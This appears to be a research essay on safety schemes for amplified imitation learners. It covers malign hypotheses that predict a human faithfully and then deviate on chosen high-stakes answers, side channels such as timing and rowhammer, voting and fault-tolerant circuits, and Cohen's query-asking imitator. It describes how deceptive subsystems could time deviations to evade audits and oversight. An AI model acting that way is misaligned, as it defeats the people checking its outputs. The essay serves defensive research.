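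Christiano described to Yudkowsky a large group of people who each work for one day and pass along other people's phone numbers, with nobody aware of the whole task. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". If the workers know only arithmetic in the morning and can learn algebra by the evening, he doubts that they could invent an advanced method for training neural networks unless they were blindly running a larger program. If they were, they couldn't tell whether the program was using the method for good or ill, and their good intentions wouldn't affect what it did.

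Christiano accepts much of this in his replies. He agrees that good agents can carry out a harmful search without knowing it, and that amplification works only if it adds ability without such a search. But he thinks a system becomes misaligned only if something in it pushes towards a bad result, so the plan is to start with agents that contain no such pressure and combine them in ways that don't create any. He also thinks that even people with little time will eventually converge on good enough answers. In his view the disagreement is about how far thinking can be broken into pieces, and he wanted to settle it by experiment.

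This dispute matters to the defence even if every human in the tree is good. A copy that answers a question about steel grades may not know that a $20 million decision depends on the answer, and the copy that uses the answer may not know either. No one can take extra care over highly influential answers without knowing which ones they are.

Yudkowsky also asks how quickly an imitation loses a human's good qualities as it becomes less exact. An imitation that behaves exactly like Christiano with a slightly lower IQ would probably still be safe. One that merely seems human to other humans might not be, because it could differ in any way people can't detect. An imitator with a fixed limit on deviations falls between these cases. It matches the human on all but a few answers, but its malign hypotheses determine which ones.

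In a later exchange, Yudkowsky went further and argued that if people could inspect each small step of a system's thinking for properties that guarantee a safe whole, they would already know enough to build a safe system directly. This seems too strong for tasks like the streetlamps, where arithmetic guarantees that small errors stay small. It is more convincing for tasks like inventing a new method, where nobody can write down how the parts determine the result.

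### Side effects of computation

A malign hypothesis could predict the engineer perfectly on every weld and still affect the world through the computer's power use, heat, radio waves or running time. Kosoy points out that "the user takes action a" and "the AI takes action a" are physically different events even if the action is the same, and that an attacker might exploit the difference.

The deviation limit doesn't cover side effects from running a hypothesis. A hypothesis that always predicts correctly never loses weight, and audits compare only the answers. In the ideal version of the imitator, a hypothesis could still have side effects after losing almost all its weight, because the imitator still runs it to find out what it predicts. To prevent those side effects, the designers would have to delete the hypothesis.

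It is hard to keep information from leaking out of a computer. *Side-channels*, a post about how information passes between a computation and the outside world, recommends physical distance as the best protection but says that even this is far from perfect. For instance, the timing of an output can carry information as far as the output itself. According to the post, leaks into the computation are easier to prevent. If a program has no clock, network access or source of randomness, and the hardware runs it correctly, its results can depend only on its inputs. An attacker inside the program would then learn nothing about the machine or its surroundings except what the inputs reveal, and so might not know what signal to send.

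Commenters doubted that real hardware could meet these conditions. Rounding errors can reveal how a processor splits up a sum. A program might also use rowhammer, a flaw in which repeated writes to one part of a computer's memory change a neighbouring part, as a clock. The post's author replied that engineers already run some programs, such as blockchain contracts, fully deterministically. An attacker would learn very little from random memory faults. At 0.2 to 20 faults per billion hours of a device's running time, training OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, which took one to three million device-hours, would produce at most about 0.06 faults on average.

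An imitator's inputs are the larger problem. The argument in *Side-channels* requires training data that would be just as likely in a universe with different physics and different minds, such as games of Go that a program plays against itself. But an imitator of a human engineer needs data full of facts about people and the world, which may well include how computers work. Kosoy describes another kind of AI design whose training phase receives no observations from outside, and thinks anything inside it would be unlikely to learn how to attack the computer. An imitator can't have such a phase, because it learns only by observing the demonstrator.

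Splitting a task more finely doesn't reduce the risk that malign hypotheses affect the machine they run on. It usually requires more calls to the imitator, so those hypotheses run for longer and have more chances to affect the machine.

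## Can the final answer survive a fixed number of bad ones?

One false answer about the welds is enough to make the city approve a dangerous footbridge, because nothing else in the tree checks it. Designers could add redundancy, so that the final answer goes wrong only if at least D answers are false. Malign hypotheses would then have to capture at least D answers for every decision they corrupt. Computer scientists have studied such designs since the 1950s, and some designs still work despite errors placed by an adversary. The designs are hard to apply here because copies of one imitator tend to make the same error at the same time.

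### Voting among agents that fail independently

Amplification makes a system less reliable if nothing corrects errors. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of its decisions, a larger system combines ten decisions, and one failure spoils the result. The larger system then fails 9.6% of the time. A second round that combines ten of these larger systems in the same way fails 63% of the time.

In 2016 Christiano coined the term "reliability amplification" for the problem of turning an agent that usually works into one that works more often. He proposed drawing three agents separately from the same source. The agents talk for a while, each proposes an action, and each then votes for every proposal it approves of. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

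If two good agents can always recognise each other's proposals, the vote fails only when at least two of the three agents are bad. With a failure probability of ε for each agent, that happens with probability

3ε² − 2ε³,

which is about 0.03% when ε is 1%. If the larger system votes on each of its ten decisions, it fails about 0.3% of the time instead of 9.6%. After the second round the figure is about 0.03% instead of 63%.

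The agents need to talk because a question can have many good answers. Suppose 99 answers are good, one is bad, and each agent picks one of the hundred at random. Three agents will usually propose three different answers, so counting matching answers won't identify a bad one. If the good agents can't recognise each other's answers as good, no voting scheme can reduce the failure rate below 1%. Long plans cause a similar problem, because an agent may propose a first step that makes sense only as part of a plan the others don't know. The agents therefore have to agree on a shared plan that any of them could continue.

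Christiano also assumed that the three agents are about equally capable. A bad agent that is much smarter than the other two could steer the choice between their proposals towards the one with a flaw they can't see. This seriously limits the defence, because a malign hypothesis may contain reasoners far more capable than the engineer.

The assumption of independence matters even more. In Christiano's model, an agent is either good on every question or bad, and each draw is an independent chance to get a good one. He treated questions on which nearly every copy fails as a separate problem, security amplification, where the goal is to make such questions harder to find. Captured answers belong to that problem, because malign hypotheses pick a question and every copy that relies on them fails on it.

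### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed how much voting can achieve when errors are close to independent. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Language models working alone had gone wrong after at most a few hundred moves.

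Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned only the next move and the position after it. The system kept making calls for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It threw away any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (short pieces of text), because confused responses tended to have one of these faults.

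If one call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, the vote picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

where k is the required lead. The table applies this formula to the whole puzzle.

| Error rate of one call | Lead of 1 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 0% | about 0% | 34% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 0% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

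The model's error rate was on the order of one in 1,000, and the system solved the puzzle without error. Most moves needed only three votes. The required lead in votes grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so at the same error rate a lead of four would probably be enough for a billion steps.

The formula assumes that every vote on every step has the same independent chance of being wrong. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had the model answer the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and it got no step wrong both times. At an error rate of one in 1,000, perfectly correlated errors would have made about ten steps wrong both times. But in the full run, when the analysis included long and badly formatted responses, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than the one or two that independence predicts. Discarding those responses removed some of the excess,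 but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

Voting lowers accuracy on any step where the model is wrong more often than right. If each call is right with probability 0.4 and the required lead is three, the vote is right only 23% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues say that one step with an abnormally high error rate can ruin a long task, and suggest rewording the prompt between votes. That could help when a particular phrase causes the errors, but not when a malign hypothesis deviates on every question about certain welds, however someone words them.

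### When voters share their mistakes

The Hanoi prompts spelled out the whole strategy, so the errors were probably slips in following it. Models that have to judge a case for themselves repeat their mistakes much more consistently. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether to accept or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions and computer programs. For repeated samples from one model, the median estimated correlation between the judgements behind the votes was 1.00, and a majority of three samples was hardly better than a single sample.

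Using different models helped, but openly available models from different families still had an average correlation of about 0.6. In a simplified version of Li and Hai's model, adding more voters with that correlation never brings the error rate of a majority vote down to zero. If each voter is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, an infinitely large committee is still wrong about 14% of the time.

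*Odds Law* (2026) expresses the loss as an effective number of voters. For n voters whose votes have correlation γ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ).

With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones. The paper also proves that, in the limit of many voters, the majority is wrong exactly when something the voters share makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right. Adding voters doesn't help in that case. A captured answer is the extreme case, because the shared cause makes every copy wrong.

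It is hard to make voters differ. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving each voter a different strategy in a mathematics competition, such as working backwards or trying small cases, did not work. On the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of them.

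Voters could instead check a proposed answer. In Watts and Sokol's *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, one model writes a response and several others vote on whether to accept it. If too few approve, the first model writes a new one. In one test, a user pressed a model to accept a wrong answer to a mathematical problem, and it gave a wrong answer 62% of the time. With six voters, at least four of whom had to approve, the rate fell to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost. In another test, a customer-service bot revealed a secret password in 22% of its responses without voters and 3.2% with them.

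Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as the procedure uses more resources, provided that some safe response has a higher approval rate than every unsafe one. They add that nobody can entirely guarantee this condition when the number of possible responses is huge. The condition probably fails if the checkers are copies of a captured imitator, because the malign hypotheses that produce a false verdict on the welds can also predict that the engineer would approve it.

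### Lies in a guessing game

Errors placed by an adversary are harder to overcome than random ones, but overcoming them can still be possible if their number is fixed. The simplest example is the Rényi–Ulam game, which the mathematicians Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam proposed independently. One player thinks of a number and may lie a limited number of times while the other tries to find it by asking yes-or-no questions.

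Without lies, 20 questions are enough to find one number among 2²⁰ (1,048,576), because each answer can halve the list. If one answer may be a lie, 25 questions are necessary. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short proof.

The lower limit comes from counting. Suppose there are n possible numbers and q questions. For each number, the answers can all be true, or exactly one of the q can be a lie, which makes q + 1 possible sequences of answers. No sequence may fit two different numbers, or the questioner couldn't tell them apart. There are only 2^q sequences of q yes-or-no answers, so

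n × (q + 1) ≤ 2^q.

With 24 questions, n can be at most 671,088, which is too few. With 25 it can be as large as 1,290,555.

To succeed in 25 questions, the questioner first asks for each of the number's 20 binary digits. If all the answers were true, they give the right number. If one was a lie, the right number differs from the one they give in a single digit, so there are 21 candidates. A lie can still come in the last five questions only if the first 20 answers were true. For the candidate that fits every answer, there are therefore six possibilities (no lie, or a lie in any of the five places), and for each of the other 20 there is one. That makes 26 possibilities, and five yes-or-no answers can distinguish 32. The questioner chooses each remaining question to divide the possibilities as evenly as possible.

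Repeating questions would be much less efficient. The questioner would have to ask for each digit twice, and a third time if the answers differed, for up to 41 questions in total. The gap widens as the number of lies grows. With 100 lies, a questioner who repeats each question until one answer has come up 101 times may need 2,120 questions, while the counting argument sets a minimum of only about 280. An efficient strategy may not quite reach that minimum, but it can do far better than repetition because each new question tests several earlier answers at once.

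In both the game and the defence, a fixed number of answers are false and are placed where they do the most harm. However, the questioner in the game combines the answers without error, while in an amplified system imitators usually do the combining too.

### Circuits with faulty parts

Work on faulty circuits deals with errors in the combining steps. A Boolean formula is a tree of simple gates that combine yes-or-no inputs. An AND gate outputs yes only if all its inputs are yes, while an OR gate outputs yes if at least one is. If the city approved a bridge whenever its load and material were both in order, a single AND gate could compute the decision.

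*Circuits Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* (Efremenko, Haeupler and colleagues, 2022) points out that no circuit can survive even one arbitrary error, because an adversary can reverse the output of the last gate. Adding another gate to check that one doesn't help, because the adversary can reverse the new gate's output instead. Theorists have therefore studied a weaker kind of fault, the short-circuit error, which Kleitman, Leighton and Ma introduced in the 1990s. A gate with this fault outputs one of its own inputs, chosen by the adversary. If it receives a yes and a no, it can output either, but if it receives two noes, it has to output no.

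A small example shows how redundancy protects even the last gate. Let x be the verdict on load and y the verdict on material. Instead of using one AND gate, feed eight inputs into four AND gates in pairs:

(x, x)  (x, y)  (x, y)  (y, y)

Two more AND gates combine the first two results and the last two, and a seventh combines their outputs. Suppose x is no, y is yes, and the top gate is faulty. Because x appears in both halves of the tree, both of the top gate's inputs are no, so it has to output no. The tree gives the right answer as long as no path from an input to the top contains more than one faulty gate, so all four bottom gates can fail at once if the other three work.

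The example is a small case of a construction in *Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* (Kalai, Lewko and Rao, 2012). The paper's main theorem is that any formula can be converted into one that still works if just under a tenth of the gates on every path are faulty, or just under a sixth if gates may have three inputs. The adversary can choose the faults after seeing the whole formula and its inputs. The new formula is larger, but only polynomially. *Optimal Short-Circuit Resilient Formulas* (Braverman, Efremenko and colleagues, 2018) raised the tolerable share of faulty gates to just under a fifth and proved that no method can reach a fifth for every formula without making some of them exponentially larger.

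A circuit is more general than a formula because several gates can use the same gate's output. Efremenko and colleagues showed how to protect any circuit when up to 1/51 of the gates on every path are faulty. The protected version of a circuit with s gates may have about s to the power of log s gates, which grows faster than any polynomial in s.

These results limit the share of faults on each path, whereas K limits the total number. Malign hypotheses could put all their deviations on one path, so keeping 100 faults below a fifth of any path would require every path to have more than 500 gates. A full binary tree that deep would be impossibly large. The older construction by Kleitman and colleagues fits better because it tolerates any e short-circuit errors in total. It runs on the order of e copies of the circuit, so that most contain no error, and takes a majority vote that is also protected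 against errors.

All these constructions assume the inputs are correct. If the engineer's imitator gives a wrong verdict on the welds, y is wrong everywhere it appears, and even a perfectly protected circuit will approve the bridge.

Imitators can also make worse errors than short circuits. The copy at the top of the footbridge tree can write "approve" even if every verdict it receives is unfavourable. Designers could limit the copy's errors to short circuits by using an ordinary program that lets it choose only among the answers it received. This would work for yes-or-no verdicts, but a copy that has to turn ten findings into a new plan can't just repeat one of them.

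### Copies of the same imitator

Suppose the city asks many copies of the imitator about the footbridge's welds and takes the majority answer. Until the next update, all the copies give the same weights to the same hypotheses. If each copy gives its most probable answer, they all give the same one, so the majority answer is no more reliable than a single copy's.

Choosing answers at random doesn't help, because the malign hypotheses have already made the false answer more likely than the true one. In the earlier example, hypothesis C and its rivals together gave the false answer "accept" a probability of about 0.65. A majority of three random copies is wrong just over 70% of the time, and a majority of 101 is wrong more than 99%.

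The copies can differ if the city asks them one after another and updates the imitator in between. With an audit rate r, malign hypotheses can still give K/r false answers on average, and they can spend all of them on this one question. The number of copies the city would need doesn't seem to appear in the literature, but the calculation is simple. To outvote K/r false answers, it needs

2K/r + 1

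copies. It audits a share r of them, so people have to supply about 2K answers. With K = 100 and r = 1%, that means 20,001 copies and about 200 human answers to a question that the engineer could have answered once. Lowering the audit rate doesn't help, because the number of copies rises in proportion and the human work stays at about 2K. Even this isn't a guarantee, since K/r is an average and the actual number of false answers could be higher.

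Repetition is less useful than the calculation suggests. All the copies answer the same question, so the city learns what the engineer would say from the first audit. At an audit rate of 1%, the city can expect that audit after about 100 copies, and the other 19,900 are pointless. Asking the engineer directly would be faster and cheaper.

Training several imitators separately, perhaps on different engineers, avoids shared weights. Taking the majority answer of three imitators helps a great deal if their malign hypotheses can't coordinate, because they will seldom deviate on the same question. If they can coordinate, using the majority may even make things worse. Suppose each of the three imitators can deviate 100 times. Corrupting a majority takes two deviations, so 300 deviations are enough to corrupt 150 decisions, while a single imitator could have corrupted only 100. The malign hypotheses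 might not need to communicate to coordinate, since each could work out which decisions are most worth corrupting.

### What a better scheme would need

Repetition fails because it adds calls without adding different questions. A better scheme would ask overlapping questions, as in the guessing game, so that changing the final answer requires many different false answers. It would also have to limit the number of calls. If it makes c calls for each original question, auditing them takes c × r human answers. Once c reaches 1/r, or 100 in the running example, the city might as well have the engineer answer every original question directly.

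Kleitman's construction far exceeds this limit. Protecting a tree against K/r = 10,000 errors would take on the order of 10,000 copies of it. At an audit rate of 1%, people would have to give on the order of 100 answers for each question in the original tree.

Latency makes the requirement even harder to meet, because one malign hypothesis can give consistent false answers throughout a batch, and overlapping questions then don't expose them. With a latency of 1,000 answers, the earlier example allowed 110,000 false answers on average. If each decision takes at least D false answers to corrupt, malign hypotheses can corrupt at most 110,000/D decisions on average. If D is 1.1 million, that average is at most 0.1, so the chance that they ever corrupt a decision is at most 10%.

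A tree of ten million questions would then have to give the right final answer with up to 11% of its answers false, wherever malign hypotheses put them. A large tally can meet this condition. Suppose a program counts ten million separate measurements for or against a conclusion, and honest answers would favour the conclusion by 70% to 30%. Reversing the result would take about two million false answers, or 20% of the total. The footbridge example fails the condition because the bridge's safety may depend on a few welds, and questions about the deck won't reveal faults in those welds, however many are asked.

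### Letting an opponent choose the errors

The limit K doesn't cover the demonstrator's own mistakes. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes a way to tolerate such mistakes in debate, where one AI system, Alice, defends a claim and another, Bob, attacks it. A human's answers to small questions settle the claim. Irving assumes that the human answers at most a fraction ε of the questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones.

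Irving's protocol lets Bob choose the errors. Before the debate, Bob commits to a rule that marks at most a share ε of all questions as unreliable. Whenever a marked question comes up, he can replace the human's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every such set of changes. Irving is less sure what happens when their abilities are limited.

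A rule that covers every possible question is far too long to write down, so Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob. For each question, the judge asks this copy whether to reject the human's answer, then resets it. The judge also tests the copy on sample questions to check that it doesn't reject too many answers. One problem is that the copy would need to have worked out much of its strategy in advance.

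The share of questions people get wrong also depends on which questions are counted. People may make few mistakes on the questions they normally get, but trained debaters might steer towards strange questions where mistakes are common. Those questions could all fall within a tiny share of the normal ones. The distribution of questions in debates is easier to observe, but we would still be assuming that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

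Wei Dai asked how anyone would set ε, since many of the questions have no known right answer to compare with the human's. He also offered a pessimistic analogy in which the debate is about one computer program, and the human is replaced by a device that can always determine whether a program will eventually stop. Bob can mark all the questions relevant to that program, because they are a tiny share of the questions about all programs. Alice then can't win unless she can prove her claim without the device.

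If imitators answer the small questions, the deviation limit provides part of what Wei Dai asked for. With updates after every audit, the 10,000 expected false answers are 0.1% of a run of ten million questions, measured on the questions the system actually gets. But if the thirteen questions about the footbridge are part of that run, Bob can mark all of them and still have 9,987 left. Alice could then never show that a sound bridge is safe. This error would at least be the less harmful kind, since the city would reject sound designs instead of approving a dangerous one.

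Irving replied that people could estimate ε by answering some questions again with more experts and more time, provided they know which distribution of questions to sample from. If they don't, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by how high it can go before useful work stops, rather than by what is safe. For the footbridge, it would prevent Bob from changing even one answer, because one bad weld is enough to block any design.

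## Could the imitator ask the human on the steps that matter?

When one bad weld can bring down a footbridge, splitting the question or asking it many times doesn't make a false answer harmless. The imitator could instead decline to answer and leave the question to the engineer, which is called a query. Unlike an audit, which comes after the imitator has answered, a query gets the engineer's answer before anyone can rely on a false one. The hard part is deciding when to ask without knowing which of the imitator's hypotheses are malign.

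### Asking when hypotheses disagree

The imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed asks when the hypotheses it takes seriously disagree. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight.
2. It keeps each hypothesis whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The designers choose α, which is a small number.
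3. For each possible answer, it finds the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives, and it gives the answer with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually sum to less than one. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator.

With α = 0.02, the imitator keeps all three hypotheses about the engineer after two rejections, because C has a weight of 0.54, A has 0.36 and B has 0.10. For the footbridge's welds, C gives "accept" a probability of 1, A gives it 0.1 and B gives it 0.7. The lowest probability for "accept" is therefore 0.1, from A, and the lowest for "reject" is 0, from C. The imitator accepts the welds with probability 0.1 and asks the engineer with probability 0.9. If A is true, the welds pass with a total probability of 0.19, compared with 0.10 if the engineer had decided alone and 1 if the imitator had used a weighted vote.

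If α were 0.5, the imitator would drop A, because 0.36 is less than half of 0.90. It would keep only C and accept the welds without asking.

As long as the imitator keeps the true hypothesis, it never gives an answer by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Malign hypotheses can then force queries, but they can't make the imitator give an answer that the demonstrator would never give.

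### What the theorems guarantee

Let δ be the prior weight of the true hypothesis, a the number of possible answers, and θ the probability of a query at a given step. Most of the bounds use the quantity

S = a × (24/δ + 12) / α³.

Cohen and colleagues prove five main theorems:

- Theorem 1: the expected sum of θ³ over all steps, for ever, is at most S. Queries therefore become rare, though they may never stop.
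- Theorem 2: the imitator keeps the true hypothesis at every step with probability at least 1 − α/δ. The remaining theorems cover the case where this happens.
- Theorem 3: at each step, add up the differences between the probabilities with which the imitator itself gives each answer and the demonstrator's probabilities. The expected sum of the cubes of these totals is at most S/(1 − α/δ), so the imitator's behaviour converges to the demonstrator's.
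- Theorem 4: over t steps, the divergence of the imitator's course of events from the demonstrator's is at most S^(1/3) × t^(2/3) / (1 − α/δ)² − ln(1 − α/δ). The average per step goes to zero, but the bound on the total keeps growing.
- Theorem 5: if an event within t steps has probability p under the demonstrator, its probability under the imitator is at most t²S / (ln X − 3 ln ln(1 + X^(1/3)))³, where X = t²S/(27p). As p goes to zero, so does this bound, but very slowly.

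Theorem 5 doesn't assume any limit on how bad an event can be. Cohen and colleagues argue that people keep devastating events very unlikely, so an imitator should keep them very unlikely too. Theorems 4 and 5 require that an action has the same effect whoever chooses it, so they don't cover the side effects of computation discussed earlier.

The designers have to set α a few orders of magnitude below δ, but they don't know δ, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general guidance on estimating it. If α is too high, the imitator may discard the correct model of the human, and if α is too low, it asks the human far too often.

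A toy example shows how the imitator behaves. A travel agent serves three fussy clients. When one needs a restaurant, the agent specifies four yes-or-no features, such as whether it has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes 3¹² hypotheses (about half a million). A client quits when some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's own preferences.

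Over 20 runs with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator averaged 486.75 ± 52.63 queries in 2¹⁵ (32,768) steps, and no client quit. All the hypotheses agree when no client needs anything, so the queries fell on the roughly 12,300 steps with a request. The imitator handled about 96% of those steps without help.

The theorems guarantee much less than the imitator achieves in this example. Theorem 1 implies at most S^(1/3) × t^(2/3) expected queries in t steps, which is about 6 × 10¹⁹ here, far more than the number of steps. Theorem 5 keeps an event's probability below 1% only if the event's probability under the agent is below about one in 10^(10²⁰). But none of the example's half million hypotheses is malign, so the example doesn't show how many queries malign hypotheses could force.

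Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) have since proposed a second use for the same imitator. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, they study AI systems that maximise a reward while staying close to an imitation of trusted people. An ordinary Bayesian imitator can't rule out strange behaviour in a new situation, and the reward-maximiser can exploit that uncertainty. An imitator that asks for help would avoid this problem in theory, but it is intractable to compute exactly, and Cohen and colleagues say nobody yet has the tools to test the proposal in practice.

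### The price of never being wrong

In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano gave a case that shows why the imitator may need to query the human so often. There are N hypotheses with equal weight, one true and the rest malign, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, all the malign hypotheses give the same catastrophic answer, and only the true one disagrees. On every other decision, a single malign hypothesis disagrees with the rest, which are right.

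Either way, the imitator sees one hypothesis disagreeing with all the others. It can't ignore that hypothesis, which might be the true one, so it has to ask the human every time. The number of queries therefore grows like N, or 1/δ. If the imitator instead followed a vote among the same hypotheses, it would make no queries and one error, which would be the catastrophe.

Cohen agreed that no imitator could do better here and added that the proven bound is worse. Since α has to be smaller than δ, S grows at least as fast as 1/δ⁴. Cohen and colleagues suggest in their paper that the imitator could first watch the demonstrator for a while and treat the resulting posterior as its new prior. That removes hypotheses that are simply wrong, but malign ones that predict accurately during this period keep the same weight relative to the truth.

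In Kosoy's simpler scheme, the number of questions the imitator asks depends on the prior ratio ε/δ. The scheme assumes yes-or-no answers, a deterministic demonstrator and known values for ε and δ. The imitator first discards every hypothesis with prior weight below δ. At each step, it adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses behind each answer. It gives an answer if that answer leads by more than ε or has all the weight, and otherwise it asks the demonstrator.

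Suppose ε is 0.05. If "reject" has a weight of 0.40 and "accept" has 0.30, the imitator rejects, because "reject" would still lead without any malign support. If "accept" has 0.38 instead, malign hypotheses might be deciding the result, so the imitator asks the human.

While the total weight is much larger than ε, the imitator asks only when the two sides are almost equal, so each query removes about half the weight. After roughly log(1/ε) queries, the remaining weight is close to ε. Each later query removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least δ, which can happen about ε/δ times. The total is therefore about

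log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

The table compares this cost with the deviation limit for a vote, once only malign rivals remain.

| Prior ratio ε/δ | Deviations with a vote | Queries needed to avoid them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 10 | about 1,000 |
| 1 million | about 20 | about 1 million |
| 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) | about 100 | about 10³⁰ |

Christiano thought there was a significant chance that the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) or more. If eight billion people each answered one question a second, 10³⁰ answers would take about four trillion years. For a demonstrator with some randomness, he expected the number of questions to grow with the square of the ratio, because malign hypotheses could then make small shifts in probability.

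Kosoy also assumes that asking the demonstrator can't make a safe course of action unsafe, but says this assumption should be questioned. It seems reasonable when the city is reviewing a design, but it could fail if the imitator is operating a crane and stops to ask with a steel beam in the air.

### Allowing a few errors

There is a middle way between asking about everything in dispute and never asking. In Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, the learner may answer "I don't know" and may also make up to k mistakes. It learns the right answer after every question. With a list of H hypotheses, it needs at most

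(k + 1) × H^(1/(k+1))

"don't know" answers. For 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, the numbers fall very quickly:

| Mistakes allowed | "Don't know" answers, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 10³⁰ |
| 1 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | about 5 million |
| 9 | about 10,000 |
| 19 | 640 |
| 100 | 0 |

When one mistake is allowed, for example, the learner follows the majority if fewer than √H hypotheses disagree with it. If the majority is wrong, only the minority survives, so fewer than √H hypotheses are left and the learner can ask about every later disagreement. If at least √H hypotheses disagree with the majority, the learner says "I don't know", and the right answer removes at least √H hypotheses, which can happen at most √H times. The learner therefore says "I don't know" at most 2√H times in total, and Sayedi and colleagues show that a slightly cleverer rule reduces this to √(2H).

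If people audit only a share r of the imitator's own answers, each permitted mistake can happen about 1/r times before an audit catches it. Nine permitted mistakes and r = 1% give up to 900 expected deviations and about 10,000 queries. The vote in the earlier example allowed 10,000 deviations at the same audit rate. A large project could manage 10,000 queries, but malign hypotheses still determine which questions the imitator gets wrong, and nine mistakes are more than enough to get a dangerous footbridge approved.

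Newer work reduces the number of unnecessary queries when designers know the distribution that ordinary questions come from. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) studies a learner that faces ordinary questions mixed with others that an adversary inserts. The learner declines at most two ordinary questions on average, however many it receives, and its mistakes grow only with the logarithm of the number of questions. If the learner doesn't know the distribution, the known guarantees are much weaker. For linear classifiers, a simple class of rules, *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) gives a method whose mistakes and unnecessary abstentions can both grow like T^(3/4) over T questions. Neither method rules out a mistake on the question that matters most.

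### Would malign hypotheses take turns?

The number of queries also depends on when malign hypotheses deviate. If 2¹⁰⁰ of them give a false answer to the same question, one query removes them all, but if each deviates on a different question, removing them takes a separate query for each. Commenters on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* disagreed about which is more likely.

Cohen expected many malign hypotheses to deviate at around the same time, because some moments are better than others for influencing the world. Spreading out their deviations would help them as a group by using up people's willingness to answer, but the hypotheses that deviated early would lose their weight without benefiting. Cohen compared this to a public good, which people want but would rather others provide.

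Christiano replied that even a selfish hypothesis has reason to avoid a crowded moment. If the imitator is 99.99% likely to query the human at the best moment, a less valuable moment with a lower chance of a query is a better choice. Similarly, firms that can sell in many countries have no reason to crowd into one until all the profit is gone. Christiano therefore thought that, faced with a billion competent malign hypotheses, designers with a billion queries would lose at least the value of the billionth-best opportunity. Random querying changes this result only by a constant factor. With two billion hypotheses and only a billion queries, some of the best two billion opportunities must have at most an even chance of a query.

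Cohen objected that the imitator asks the human whenever a hypothesis it takes seriously deviates, so the designers don't have to decide where to use a fixed number of queries. If α is low enough, a malign hypothesis can expect a query whenever it deviates, so it gains nothing by deviating first. It might wait, hoping that other hypotheses will trigger so many queries that people lose patience and the designers quietly raise α. But some hypotheses would have to deviate first, and Cohen saw no reason why any would.

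Hubinger thought this relied too much on malign hypotheses being bad at coordination. Cohen answered that they can't communicate and get only one chance each, and that any hypothesis can benefit from the others' cooperation without contributing. Hubinger pointed out that the list also includes hypotheses that do cooperate, which could all imitate the demonstrator perfectly until the imitator no longer consults the true hypothesis, then deviate together. Cohen replied that this can't happen if α is low enough. Theorem 2 supports his reply by limiting the probability that the imitator stops consulting the true hypothesis to α/δ.

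Coordination therefore mainly affects how much human time the imitator needs, as long as the designers choose α well and keep answering queries. Cohen's argument gives a reason to hope for fewer than ε/δ queries, but it doesn't give a smaller number that designers could rely on. If they stop answering after a billion queries, Christiano's argument applies again.

### Queries in a large tree

Christiano worried that in a tree of N calls, each call might need an error of only about 1/N. The conservative imitator's design shows why. When the imitator keeps the true model, its probability of giving an answer without querying is at most the demonstrator's probability of giving that answer. Queries add at most θ times the demonstrator's probability, so the total is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's. In the weld example, θ was 0.9 and the chance of acceptance rose from 0.10 to 0.19, exactly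 1.9 times as high.

These factors can multiply from call to call, so even a θ of 1/N at every call allows a combined factor of about 2.7. This argument guarantees a combined factor close to one only if the whole tree makes far fewer than one query on average. An imitator can query that rarely only after learning a great deal about the demonstrator.

If queries grow at least as fast as N, as Christiano expected, people would have to answer at least ten million questions for a tree of ten million calls, enough to answer the whole tree themselves. That effort is worthwhile only if the same imitator is then used on many more trees. Cohen had not proved that the error could be made this small. The closest result had a constant factor of about 40 and depended on the truth's prior weight, though Cohen was 75% confident that the weakness lay in the proof rather than the imitator.

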